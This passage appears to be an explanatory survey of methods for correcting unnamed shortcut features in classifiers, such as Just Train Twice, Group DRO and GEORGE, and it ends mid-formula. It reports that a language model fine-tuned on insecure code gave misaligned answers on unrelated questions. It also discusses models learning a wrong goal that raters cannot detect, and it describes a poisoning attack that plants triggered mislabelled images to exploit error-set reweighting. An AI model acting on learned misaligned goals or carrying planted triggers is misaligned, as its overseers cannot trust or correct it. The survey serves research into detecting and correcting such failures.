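# Correcting unknown unwanted behaviours when nobody can name what to look for

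## What an unknown shortcut is and why ordinary training learns it

A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples learns to use whatever in them predicts the label, including features that are not what the label describes. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a thin drain, so in one collection of chest X-rays, many images of patients with the condition also show a drain. A classifier trained on those images can learn to look for the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give this as a typical failure of ordinary training.

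The drain is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but that the designers don't want the model to use. The feature they do want it to use, here the appearance of the lung itself, is the *intended feature*. (Researchers also call shortcuts spurious features, spurious correlations or biases.) Once somebody has noticed a shortcut, developers can train against it fairly directly. An unnoticed shortcut is harder to correct because developers cannot describe the fault. Researchers have tried to correct such shortcuts by learning from a first model's mistakes, by inferring hidden groups in the data, by training several models to disagree with one another, and by searching a model's internals for features without using labels.

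### The Waterbirds images

Much of this research uses the same small image set, Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, using birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto scenes from another. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The backgrounds are swapped for the other 5% of each. The shortcut is to classify the image by its background instead of by the bird, which is the intended feature. Because the shortcut was planted deliberately, researchers can measure how much a model depends on it, even when they are testing a method that gets no hint of it.

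A *group* is a set of examples that share a class and a shortcut value, and a *group label* records which group an example belongs to. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each. (*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) gives the same numbers with the two kinds of bird swapped, which must be a mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues report 56 waterbirds on land.) The table shows each group's size, the accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the background, and the test accuracy of a real network after standard training, as measured by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

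| Group | Training images | Background-only model | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 72.6% |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the *exceptions*, the examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The background-only model gets all 240 wrong and everything else right, so its average accuracy is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95.0%, which would probably satisfy a developer who saw only that figure.

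*Worst-group accuracy* is the usual measure for catching such a model. For a classifier $f$ it is the accuracy on whichever group $g$ comes out lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right]$$

where $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. The background-only model scores zero. The real network in the last column scores 72.6%, against an average of 97.3%. That average depends on a convention worth knowing about. The test set contains as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* images, and later papers often follow them. The plain mean of the four figures in the table is 85.4%.

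Real networks can behave very much like the imaginary one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. After a single pass over the data, it reached 93.8% accuracy on average but 6.7% in the worst group. After 300 passes, those figures rose to 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified nearly every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but still misclassified two in five new images from its worst group.

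### What the training objective rewards

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of this average. A model can sacrifice them almost for free.

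Sagawa and colleagues proposed to minimise the loss of the worst group instead. Their method, *Group DRO* (for distributionally robust optimisation), has the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$ alone. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on, and scales each example's effect on the model by the weight of its group. On Waterbirds this brought worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, against 63.7% for standard training tuned in the same way, and average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The method needs some restraint on the network, such as stopping early or penalising large weights. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct.

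Group DRO also needs a group label on every training image, and people can only write those labels once they know that the background matters. Liu and colleagues therefore treat Group DRO as an upper bound on how well a method without group labels can perform, and such methods are now usually compared against it.

### Why networks prefer the easy feature

The averaging explains why standard training can leave a shortcut in place, but not why a network would rely on the background when the bird is the better predictor. The common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn the easier of two predictive features.

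Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other. Either half was enough to classify every image correctly. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle half made no difference to their output. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It analyses the top-ranked components of networks trained on the same task and finds that they do respond to the vehicle half. So a network may contain the harder feature, here the vehicle, even when its predictions never show it.

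LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network learns the easy feature ahead of the intended one in a small artificial case. Each input is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1. The intended feature is the first two numbers taken together. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither is useful without the other. The third number is the easy feature, and it equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The proof follows a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual procedure, which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch of examples. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the sign that makes it useful. That weight then grows exponentially and becomes much larger than the others. Soon the network classifies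 the examples where the third number equals the label by a wide margin. Their loss is then close to zero, and the updates to the weights on the first two numbers are too small for those weights to catch up.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the ordinary examples and to zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. But the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow. For a fixed share, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule too, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. The rise on Waterbirds from 6.7% after one pass to 60.0% after 300 is consistent with this, though a ResNet-50 is very different from a two-layer network.

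How much data the switch takes is something Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ then has a total cost in bits of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule itself, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. The background rule is short but makes mistakes; the bird rule is long and makes fewer. The bird rule becomes the cheaper of the two once

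$$N > \frac{L(\text{bird}) - L(\text{background})}{D(\text{background}) - D(\text{bird})}$$

With invented numbers, if the bird rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down but saves a tenth of a bit per image, the switch comes at 100,000 images. On coloured images of handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to the next in the order this account predicts. But more data is not always better, because past a further threshold, complicated clues about which *environment* an image comes from save enough bits to be worth learning. An environment is a part of the data within which the shortcut's link to the label has a particular strength, and these clues may fail in a new one.

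If the background is always right, it predicts as well as the bird does, so the fraction's denominator is zero and no amount of data will bring about the switch.

It is not settled what makes a pattern "easy" for a network to learn, though the name simplicity bias suggests that it is simplicity. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for closer study of how networks change during training, suggests that the bias may actually be towards patterns that occur often, which in natural data also tend to be simple. What is easy to learn also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that, in simplified networks, a variant of gradient descent called spectral gradient descent does not build up its solution gradually in the way ordinary gradient descent does. The network's starting point matters too. In an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim,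 Kim and Moon, 2026), a network trained from scratch to tell dogs from cats relied on fur colour, which matched the label in 95% of the training images. When the same network had first been trained on a large photo collection that included dogs and cats, it relied mostly on the animal itself.

### A slower shortcut behind the first

If networks learn shortcuts early, a natural way to find an unknown shortcut is to look at what a network learns first. Several methods, including Just Train Twice, depend on this. Lim and colleagues give a reason to expect this approach to work and a case where it does not.

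Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel divides what a network can learn into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. In the simplest setting, the remaining error along a direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time, so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues faster. For a linear network, Lim and colleagues showed that features shared by large clusters of examples get large eigenvalues and keep more influence over the output after training. A background that matches the label in 95% of the images is one such feature. They then defined *availability*, a score for how closely a candidate set of labels aligns with the fast directions. With a pretrained network on ordinary Waterbirds, the labels that matched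 the network's shortcut behaviour scored higher than the true labels, as the theory predicts.

A problem appeared when Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The network first labelled every image a landbird, which is correct for 77% of the training images, so the class imbalance had itself become a shortcut, and a very quick one to learn. The network learned the background later. Early in training it learned the background more slowly than the true labels, and the background's availability stayed below that of the labels throughout. Yet its predictions on test images ended up closer to the background than to the birds. Lim and colleagues suspect that the network came to rely on the background because it agrees with the label far more often than "always landbird" does, but they leave the question open.

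A developer who used availability to detect shortcuts would have found the class imbalance and ruled out the background. It is hard to tell how common this is outside a doctored image set, partly because the standard tests seldom check for it. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises Waterbirds and a similar set of celebrity faces for containing only simple shortcuts that networks learn very early.

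### When the data cannot settle the question

Suppose someone deletes the 240 exceptions from Waterbirds. In the 4,555 images that remain, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. "Classify by bird" and "classify by background" now give the same answer on every image, and so does any mixture of the two. This is *underspecification*: several different rules fit the training data equally well, so the data give no grounds for choosing between them. Lee and colleagues define it through the set of all rules whose expected loss $\mathcal{L}$ on data like the training data is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

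$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the network could represent. Holding back some of the data for testing does not help, because all the members of the set do well on the held-back examples too. Standard training nevertheless returns one of them, and simplicity bias makes it likely to be the shortcut. Training ten networks instead of one is little protection when all ten have the same bias.

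In the original Waterbirds training set, the correlation between background and label is incomplete because 240 images are exceptions. Removing them makes the correlation complete. A single labelled picture of a duck in a forest would then be enough to tell a rule based on the bird from one based on the background, but it would have to come from outside the training set.

### Three degrees of ignorance

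A developer's options for dealing with a shortcut depend on whether anyone can name it and whether the training data contain exceptions to it.

1. The shortcut is named. Somebody knows that the background matters and can label the groups, and Group DRO or something like it applies.
2. The shortcut is unnamed, but the training data contain exceptions. The 240 mismatched birds are in the data with nothing to mark them out. A method can try to find them, for instance by checking which images a first model gets wrong.
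3. The shortcut is unnamed and there are no exceptions. No training example counts against the background rule, and a model that follows it makes no errors from which to learn. Any correction has to draw on information from outside the labelled training data.

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, developers can seldom name the shortcut. Suppose they train a chatbot on human ratings. If they knew that raters were rewarding a confident tone instead of accuracy, they could correct for it, but the worry is that raters may be rewarding features nobody has identified. Sometimes the ratings will contain exceptions, because a few careful raters marked down a confident wrong answer. But if a false answer fools every rater, the ratings contain no exception. Training data also contain no exception when a model has learned a wrong goal that leads to the same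 actions as the right one in every situation the training covered. Lee and colleagues' argument about image and text classifiers applies directly here. Good behaviour on more data of the same kind cannot show which of the two goals the model has learned.

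## Just Train Twice and other methods that learn from a first model's mistakes

If a shortcut has exceptions in the training data, a model that relies on it will tend to get them wrong. A developer can therefore use the model's mistakes as a rough list of the exceptions without knowing what the shortcut is. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with two ordinary training runs.

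1. Train a first model by standard training and stop after $T$ steps.
2. Run it on the training data and collect every example it misclassifies. These form the *error set* $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again by standard training, and discard the first.

The second model therefore minimises

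$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $c_i$ is $\lambda$ if the first model got example $i$ wrong and 1 if it got it right.

With $\lambda = 1$ this is standard training again.

### A worked example on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose 60 passes over the data for the first model and a factor of 100. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it must have had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is in the error set, so the other rows of this table can be worked out approximately.

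| Group | Training images | In the error set | Copies after upweighting | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |

For waterbirds on land, the new share is

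$$\frac{49 \times 100 + 7}{257 \times 100 + 4{,}538} = \frac{4{,}907}{30{,}238} \approx 16.2\%$$

Classifying by background is right on 95.0% of the original training images but only 60.9% of the new training set, so a model can no longer get a low average loss that way. Among landbirds the correlation has reversed, with more copies on water than on land.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and a half-trained network misclassifies many images of the rarer class whatever the background.

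### Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had already used one model's errors to train another, but they trained the two side by side. They first experimented with coloured digits, where 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the possible shortcut, the bias lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. So the correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended feature. In the harmful case, the loss on the 1% of training images with unusual colours rose at first, and began to fall only when the loss on the rest was close to zero.

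Learning from Failure exaggerates this early phase. One network, the biased one, trains with a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the labelled class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an example whose labelled class gets 90% probability keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one at 1% keeps only 10%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already finds easy.

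The main network trains at the same time, with each example weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the main network. Suppose the biased network gives the right class a probability of 5% for a waterbird on land, and the main network gives it 60%. The weight is then 0.85. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, it is 0.04.

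On the coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, slightly above the 71.3% of Group DRO, which used colour labels. With ordinary cross-entropy instead of the special loss, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary network learns something about the digits as well as the colours and classifies about half of the exceptions correctly, so its errors don't reliably indicate where the colour misleads.

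CVaR DRO (the letters stand for conditional value at risk) uses only one model. At each step it trains on whichever fraction $\alpha$ of the examples currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{S:\,|S| = \alpha n}\; \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \in S} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The method is appealing because no group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data can have an average loss above this value, so lowering it protects all such groups, including ones nobody has thought of. But the method also has to protect every arbitrary collection of difficult images, most of which have nothing to do with a shortcut.

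### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is words like "never", which are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tuned all the methods on validation data with group labels, and the results depend heavily on this tuning.

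| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (has group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Across the four datasets, JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy is below that of the best method on each dataset by a mean of 4.2 percentage points.

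The 75% is an average of results ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, the first model's mistakes did little to single out the worst group, which made up 2.2% of the error set and 1.0% of the training data. On CivilComments, JTT mostly rebalanced the two classes, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks. Toxic comments were over-represented in the error set by a factor of about 8.5, whichever demographic group they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were almost absent. Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are better evidence that the method can weaken a shortcut.

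### Why the particular images hardly matter

Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. This makes sense if the benefit comes from the proportions of the four groups, since any image of a waterbird in a forest counts about equally against the background rule.

The proportions matter a good deal. Removing the waterbirds on water from the first model's list lowered accuracy to 80.7%, even though they are not exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried upweighting only the exceptions, all together, using the true group labels to find them. That gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. The first model's list worked better than a perfect list of exceptions, probably because upweighting it also corrects the class imbalance.

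In a further experiment that fits this reading, Liu and colleagues replaced the non-exceptions in the error set with random non-exceptions of either class, and accuracy fell markedly. Nearly all the original non-exceptions were waterbirds, whereas about three in four random non-exceptions are landbirds. Liu and colleagues suggest this change in class balance as one explanation for the drop but do not rule out others.

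### Why the error set should stay fixed for a while

CVaR DRO reselects its high-loss examples at every step. To test whether this explains its weaker results, Liu and colleagues made JTT more like it by recomputing the error set from the second model's mistakes at regular intervals during training.

| Error set recomputed | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Every 10 passes | 77.1% |
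| Every 20 passes | 72.1% |
| Every 30 passes | 86.8% |
| Every 50 passes | 88.6% |
| Never | 86.7% |

Updating the error set frequently made results much worse, but occasional updates did no harm, and updating it every 50 passes gave the best result. The set therefore has to stay fixed for many passes, but not for all of training.

The likely reason is that once the model has trained on many copies of a waterbird in a forest, it classifies that image correctly and the image leaves the set. Other difficult images take its place, so training does less to discourage the background rule and the model can drift back to it. Liu and colleagues' observations of CVaR DRO are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its high-loss examples swung between 1% and 10%, and at times the method upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. JTT upweights nearly 90%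 of them throughout. Liu and colleagues still leave the question of why a fixed set works better to future theoretical work.

The list of suspected exceptions can stay fixed while the weights change during training. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, found that constant weights lose their effect as training continues on coloured digits. Accuracy on unbiased test images rose sharply in the first few passes and then declined, because the network memorised the few exceptions, which then stopped contributing to its updates. Their method keeps the list but recalculates the weights at every step, scaling down the other examples so that both groups contribute equally to the gradient.

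### Stopping the first model at the right time

All the methods so far depend on a first model that has learned the shortcut but not yet its exceptions. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse with 20 or 100.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that large networks trained for too long reach zero training error by memorising the small groups, which leaves the error set empty. Their method doesn't use an error set. It trains a network on one part of the data, then retrains only the final layer, with Group DRO, on another part that the network has not had the chance to memorise. This second part needs group labels.

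Stopping the first model's training too early produces the wrong errors. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds, their network at first classified every image as a landbird. An error set taken then would contain all the waterbirds and no landbirds, so it would carry no information about the background.

Zhao and colleagues try to make the timing less critical. They train two biased networks together and update both on the examples that both classify with confidence. If only one network is confident about an example, it has probably memorised it, and the training step pushes that network to forget it. They score each example by its average difficulty over many points in training, so nobody has to pick the best moment to stop. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also avoids a hard division into right and wrong answers. It uses the probabilities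 a trained model gives to the true labels to choose a small correction to the model's final layer.

### Wrong labels look like exceptions

If a photo of a waterbird on a lake is mislabelled "landbird", the first model makes the same kind of error on it as on a real landbird on a lake. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters by flipping a random share of the training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy; END is the paper's own method.

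| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
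| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, flipping 10% of the labels creates about 480 wrong ones, twice the number of exceptions. Flipping 30% creates about 1,440, and if the first model's predictions differ from most of these labels, a hundred copies of each mislabelled image will far outnumber the correctly labelled images. JTT's average accuracy with 30% flipped was 10.7%, far worse than guessing between two classes, so the second model had largely learned to give the opposite of the right answer.

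These figures probably overstate the harm to a careful user, because Oh and colleagues followed the original set-up, apparently without adjusting it to the noise. A factor of 1 turns JTT back into standard training, so someone who retuned it for the noisy data with a sound validation set should not end up at 2.7% when standard training gets 62.9%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.3% for JTT and 73.1% for Group DRO on a coloured-digit dataset in which a quarter of the labels are wrong.

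Learning from Failure is vulnerable to label noise because it trains its biased network with generalised cross-entropy. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that this loss was originally a remedy for noisy labels, since a network trained with it fits the clean, easy examples first and is slow to memorise the mislabelled ones. Learning from Failure then gives high weight to whatever the biased network has failed to fit, which can include mislabelled examples. It is less clear why the method withstood the noise on Waterbirds and not on CelebA.

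An attacker can plant wrong labels. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (*Like Oil and Water*, 2025) added a few mislabelled images with a hidden trigger to the training data, so that the model would misclassify any new image containing the trigger. On Waterbirds, JTT's error set included 98.5% of the planted images and 94.6% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed the planted images from the error set by hand.

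They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no threshold on the loss can separate mislabelled images from real exceptions. If an image in the group that the first model classifies best is given a false label, the model still assigns a high probability to the true class. The false label therefore gets a very low probability, lower on average than any genuine group gets for its true label. With high probability, the mislabelled image then has a higher loss than a real exception, so a threshold low enough to catch the exceptions also catches it. Cleaning the data first does not solve the problem, because filters that remove suspicious examples also remove exceptions. With one such filter, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the experimenters prevented it from removing exceptions.

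### Uncertainty and trusted examples instead of errors

END, Oh and colleagues' method, selects examples on which the first model is uncertain, whether or not it gets them wrong. If a mislabelled waterbird is on a lake, bird and background agree, so the model confidently answers "waterbird" and END doesn't select the image. If a waterbird is in a forest, the two conflict, and the model should be uncertain. In the table above, END loses little accuracy on clean data and holds up well under noise. But it only works if the first model has learned something about the birds. A model that relied entirely on the background would be confidently wrong about the waterbird in the forest, and END would not select it. Oh and colleagues therefore penalise overconfidence and average over many versions of the first model. Even so, exceptions made up at most 30% of the selected images on Waterbirds with 30%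 noise, compared with about 5% of the training data.

The test of END on real measurement errors is also useful, since random flips are artificial. The task was to predict how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, using naturally noisy laboratory data. On one dataset, upweighting the examples with the highest loss raised the worst-group error from 0.860 to 1.196, while END lowered it to 0.785.

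Jo and colleagues don't use a first model. They take validation images that people have identified as exceptions and compare the training images with them, one class at a time, using *optimal transport*, which measures how far the points in one collection must move to match another. Training images that bring the two collections closer get more weight. A landbird in a forest that is mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this method still had 85.3% worst-group accuracy, while Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% and a method that corrects labels by looking at similar images fell from 91.0% to 68.9%. When the wrong labels were all among the exceptions, with 60% of the exceptions' labels flipped, the label-correcting method had 7.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 78.3% for Jo and colleagues'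 method.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) takes a similar approach, estimating how each training example affects performance on a trusted set with group labels. The method's accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were corrupted. Both methods are robust because they rely on examples that somebody has sorted into groups. That person must already know the shortcut, so neither method helps against one that nobody has noticed.

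### Sharper first models

On clean data, methods that learn from a first model have nearly matched Group DRO on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 83.8% for JTT, 90.4% for AFR and 90.6% for Group DRO. AFR weights examples by a first model's loss, then retrains only the network's last layer. On CelebA it reaches 82.0%, compared with 89.3% for Group DRO. Like earlier methods, AFR does much worse when labels are wrong. In Jo and colleagues' own runs on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7% when 10% of the labels were flipped.

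Another way to improve the list of exceptions is to make the first model worse at the real task. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. It removes the directions of the class names' text representations, such as that of "a photo of a waterbird", from the image representations. A first classifier trained on what remains lacks much of the information about the bird, so it relies more on the background. On Waterbirds, 44.3% of the examples it misclassified were from the worst group, against 24.1% for JTT with the same CLIP network. The misclassified examples also included slightly more of that group (80.4% against 78.6%).

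For this, developers need to name only the intended feature, which they usually can, and not the shortcut. This is harder when the intended feature is something like "honest" or "helpful", because a text model's representation of the word may include features that raters confuse with honesty or helpfulness.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

Nam and colleagues state openly that their method assumes exceptions exist. Every method that reweights training examples has to assume this, as a short argument shows. Suppose a rule that uses the shortcut has zero loss on each training example. Then for any weights $w_i$,

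$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) = 0$$

and the rule remains a perfect solution however cleverly someone chooses the weights. With the 240 mismatched birds deleted from Waterbirds, a first model would still make some mistakes early in training, on small birds or blurred backgrounds. JTT would copy those images a hundred times, and the background would give the right answer on every copy.

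Fine-tuning a language model can produce this situation. Liu and colleagues' two text datasets were classification tasks, where wrong answers are easy to recognise. But in 2025, researchers found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as those about ethics or personal advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning, in which the model learns a broader trait that happens to go along with the code. If every training example is insecure code, none contradicts the broader trait, so the first model's errors don't identify useful examples for correcting it.

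The method in that paper instead looks for the unwanted trait inside the model. It identifies the trait without labels, then removes the part of each training update that would make the model rely on it more. On a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning reached.

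## Inferring the hidden groups

Just Train Twice gives more weight to the training examples that a first model got wrong. A developer can instead use a first model to infer the missing group labels, then train with Group DRO or a similar method as if people had written those labels. The final training step can use the strongest method available, but errors in the inferred labels carry over into it. Like Just Train Twice, this approach needs exceptions in the training data.

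### Clustering what a network has learned

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups inside a trained network. Their method, GEORGE, has four steps.

1. Train a network by standard training on the ordinary class labels.
2. For each training image, record the activations of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. Compress these lists to fewer dimensions.
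3. Cluster the images of each class separately.
4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The clusters should be useful because the network's answer depends only on those activations. If its accuracy differs between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the two groups must have different distributions of activations, and a larger gap in accuracy makes them easier to separate. Ordinary clustering algorithms still tended to miss small clusters, which matter most here. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than the number with the best separation score, then filters out those that look spurious.

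Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. The clusters matched the true groups only roughly. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 91% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. On CelebA, blond men made up 14% of the best-matching cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the activations of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large photo collection, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On their other datasets, BiT gave worse results than the original network, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two.

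The method also worked on a set of skin-lesion photographs in which 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch. Its clusters separated images with a patch from those without. In 70% of runs they also picked out benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, a distinction the class labels don't record. But training on these clusters brought no real improvement for either group, and neither did Group DRO with the true groups. Some lesions may be harder to classify however the groups are weighted in training.

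### Invariance across environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, reconstruct environments, which differ in how well the shortcut predicts the label. Their method (EIIL) builds on *invariant learning*, which uses data from several known environments to find features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. For two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$, the condition is

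$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2\,] \quad \text{for every } h$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of image $x$. Among images that look the same to the model, the proportion of waterbirds should not depend on the environment. Suppose one photographer finds 99% of waterbirds on water and another finds 80%. A model that represents only the background violates the condition, because "water" means something different in each collection. A model that represents only the bird can satisfy it.

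Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the condition into a training objective:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|_{w=1} \Big)$$

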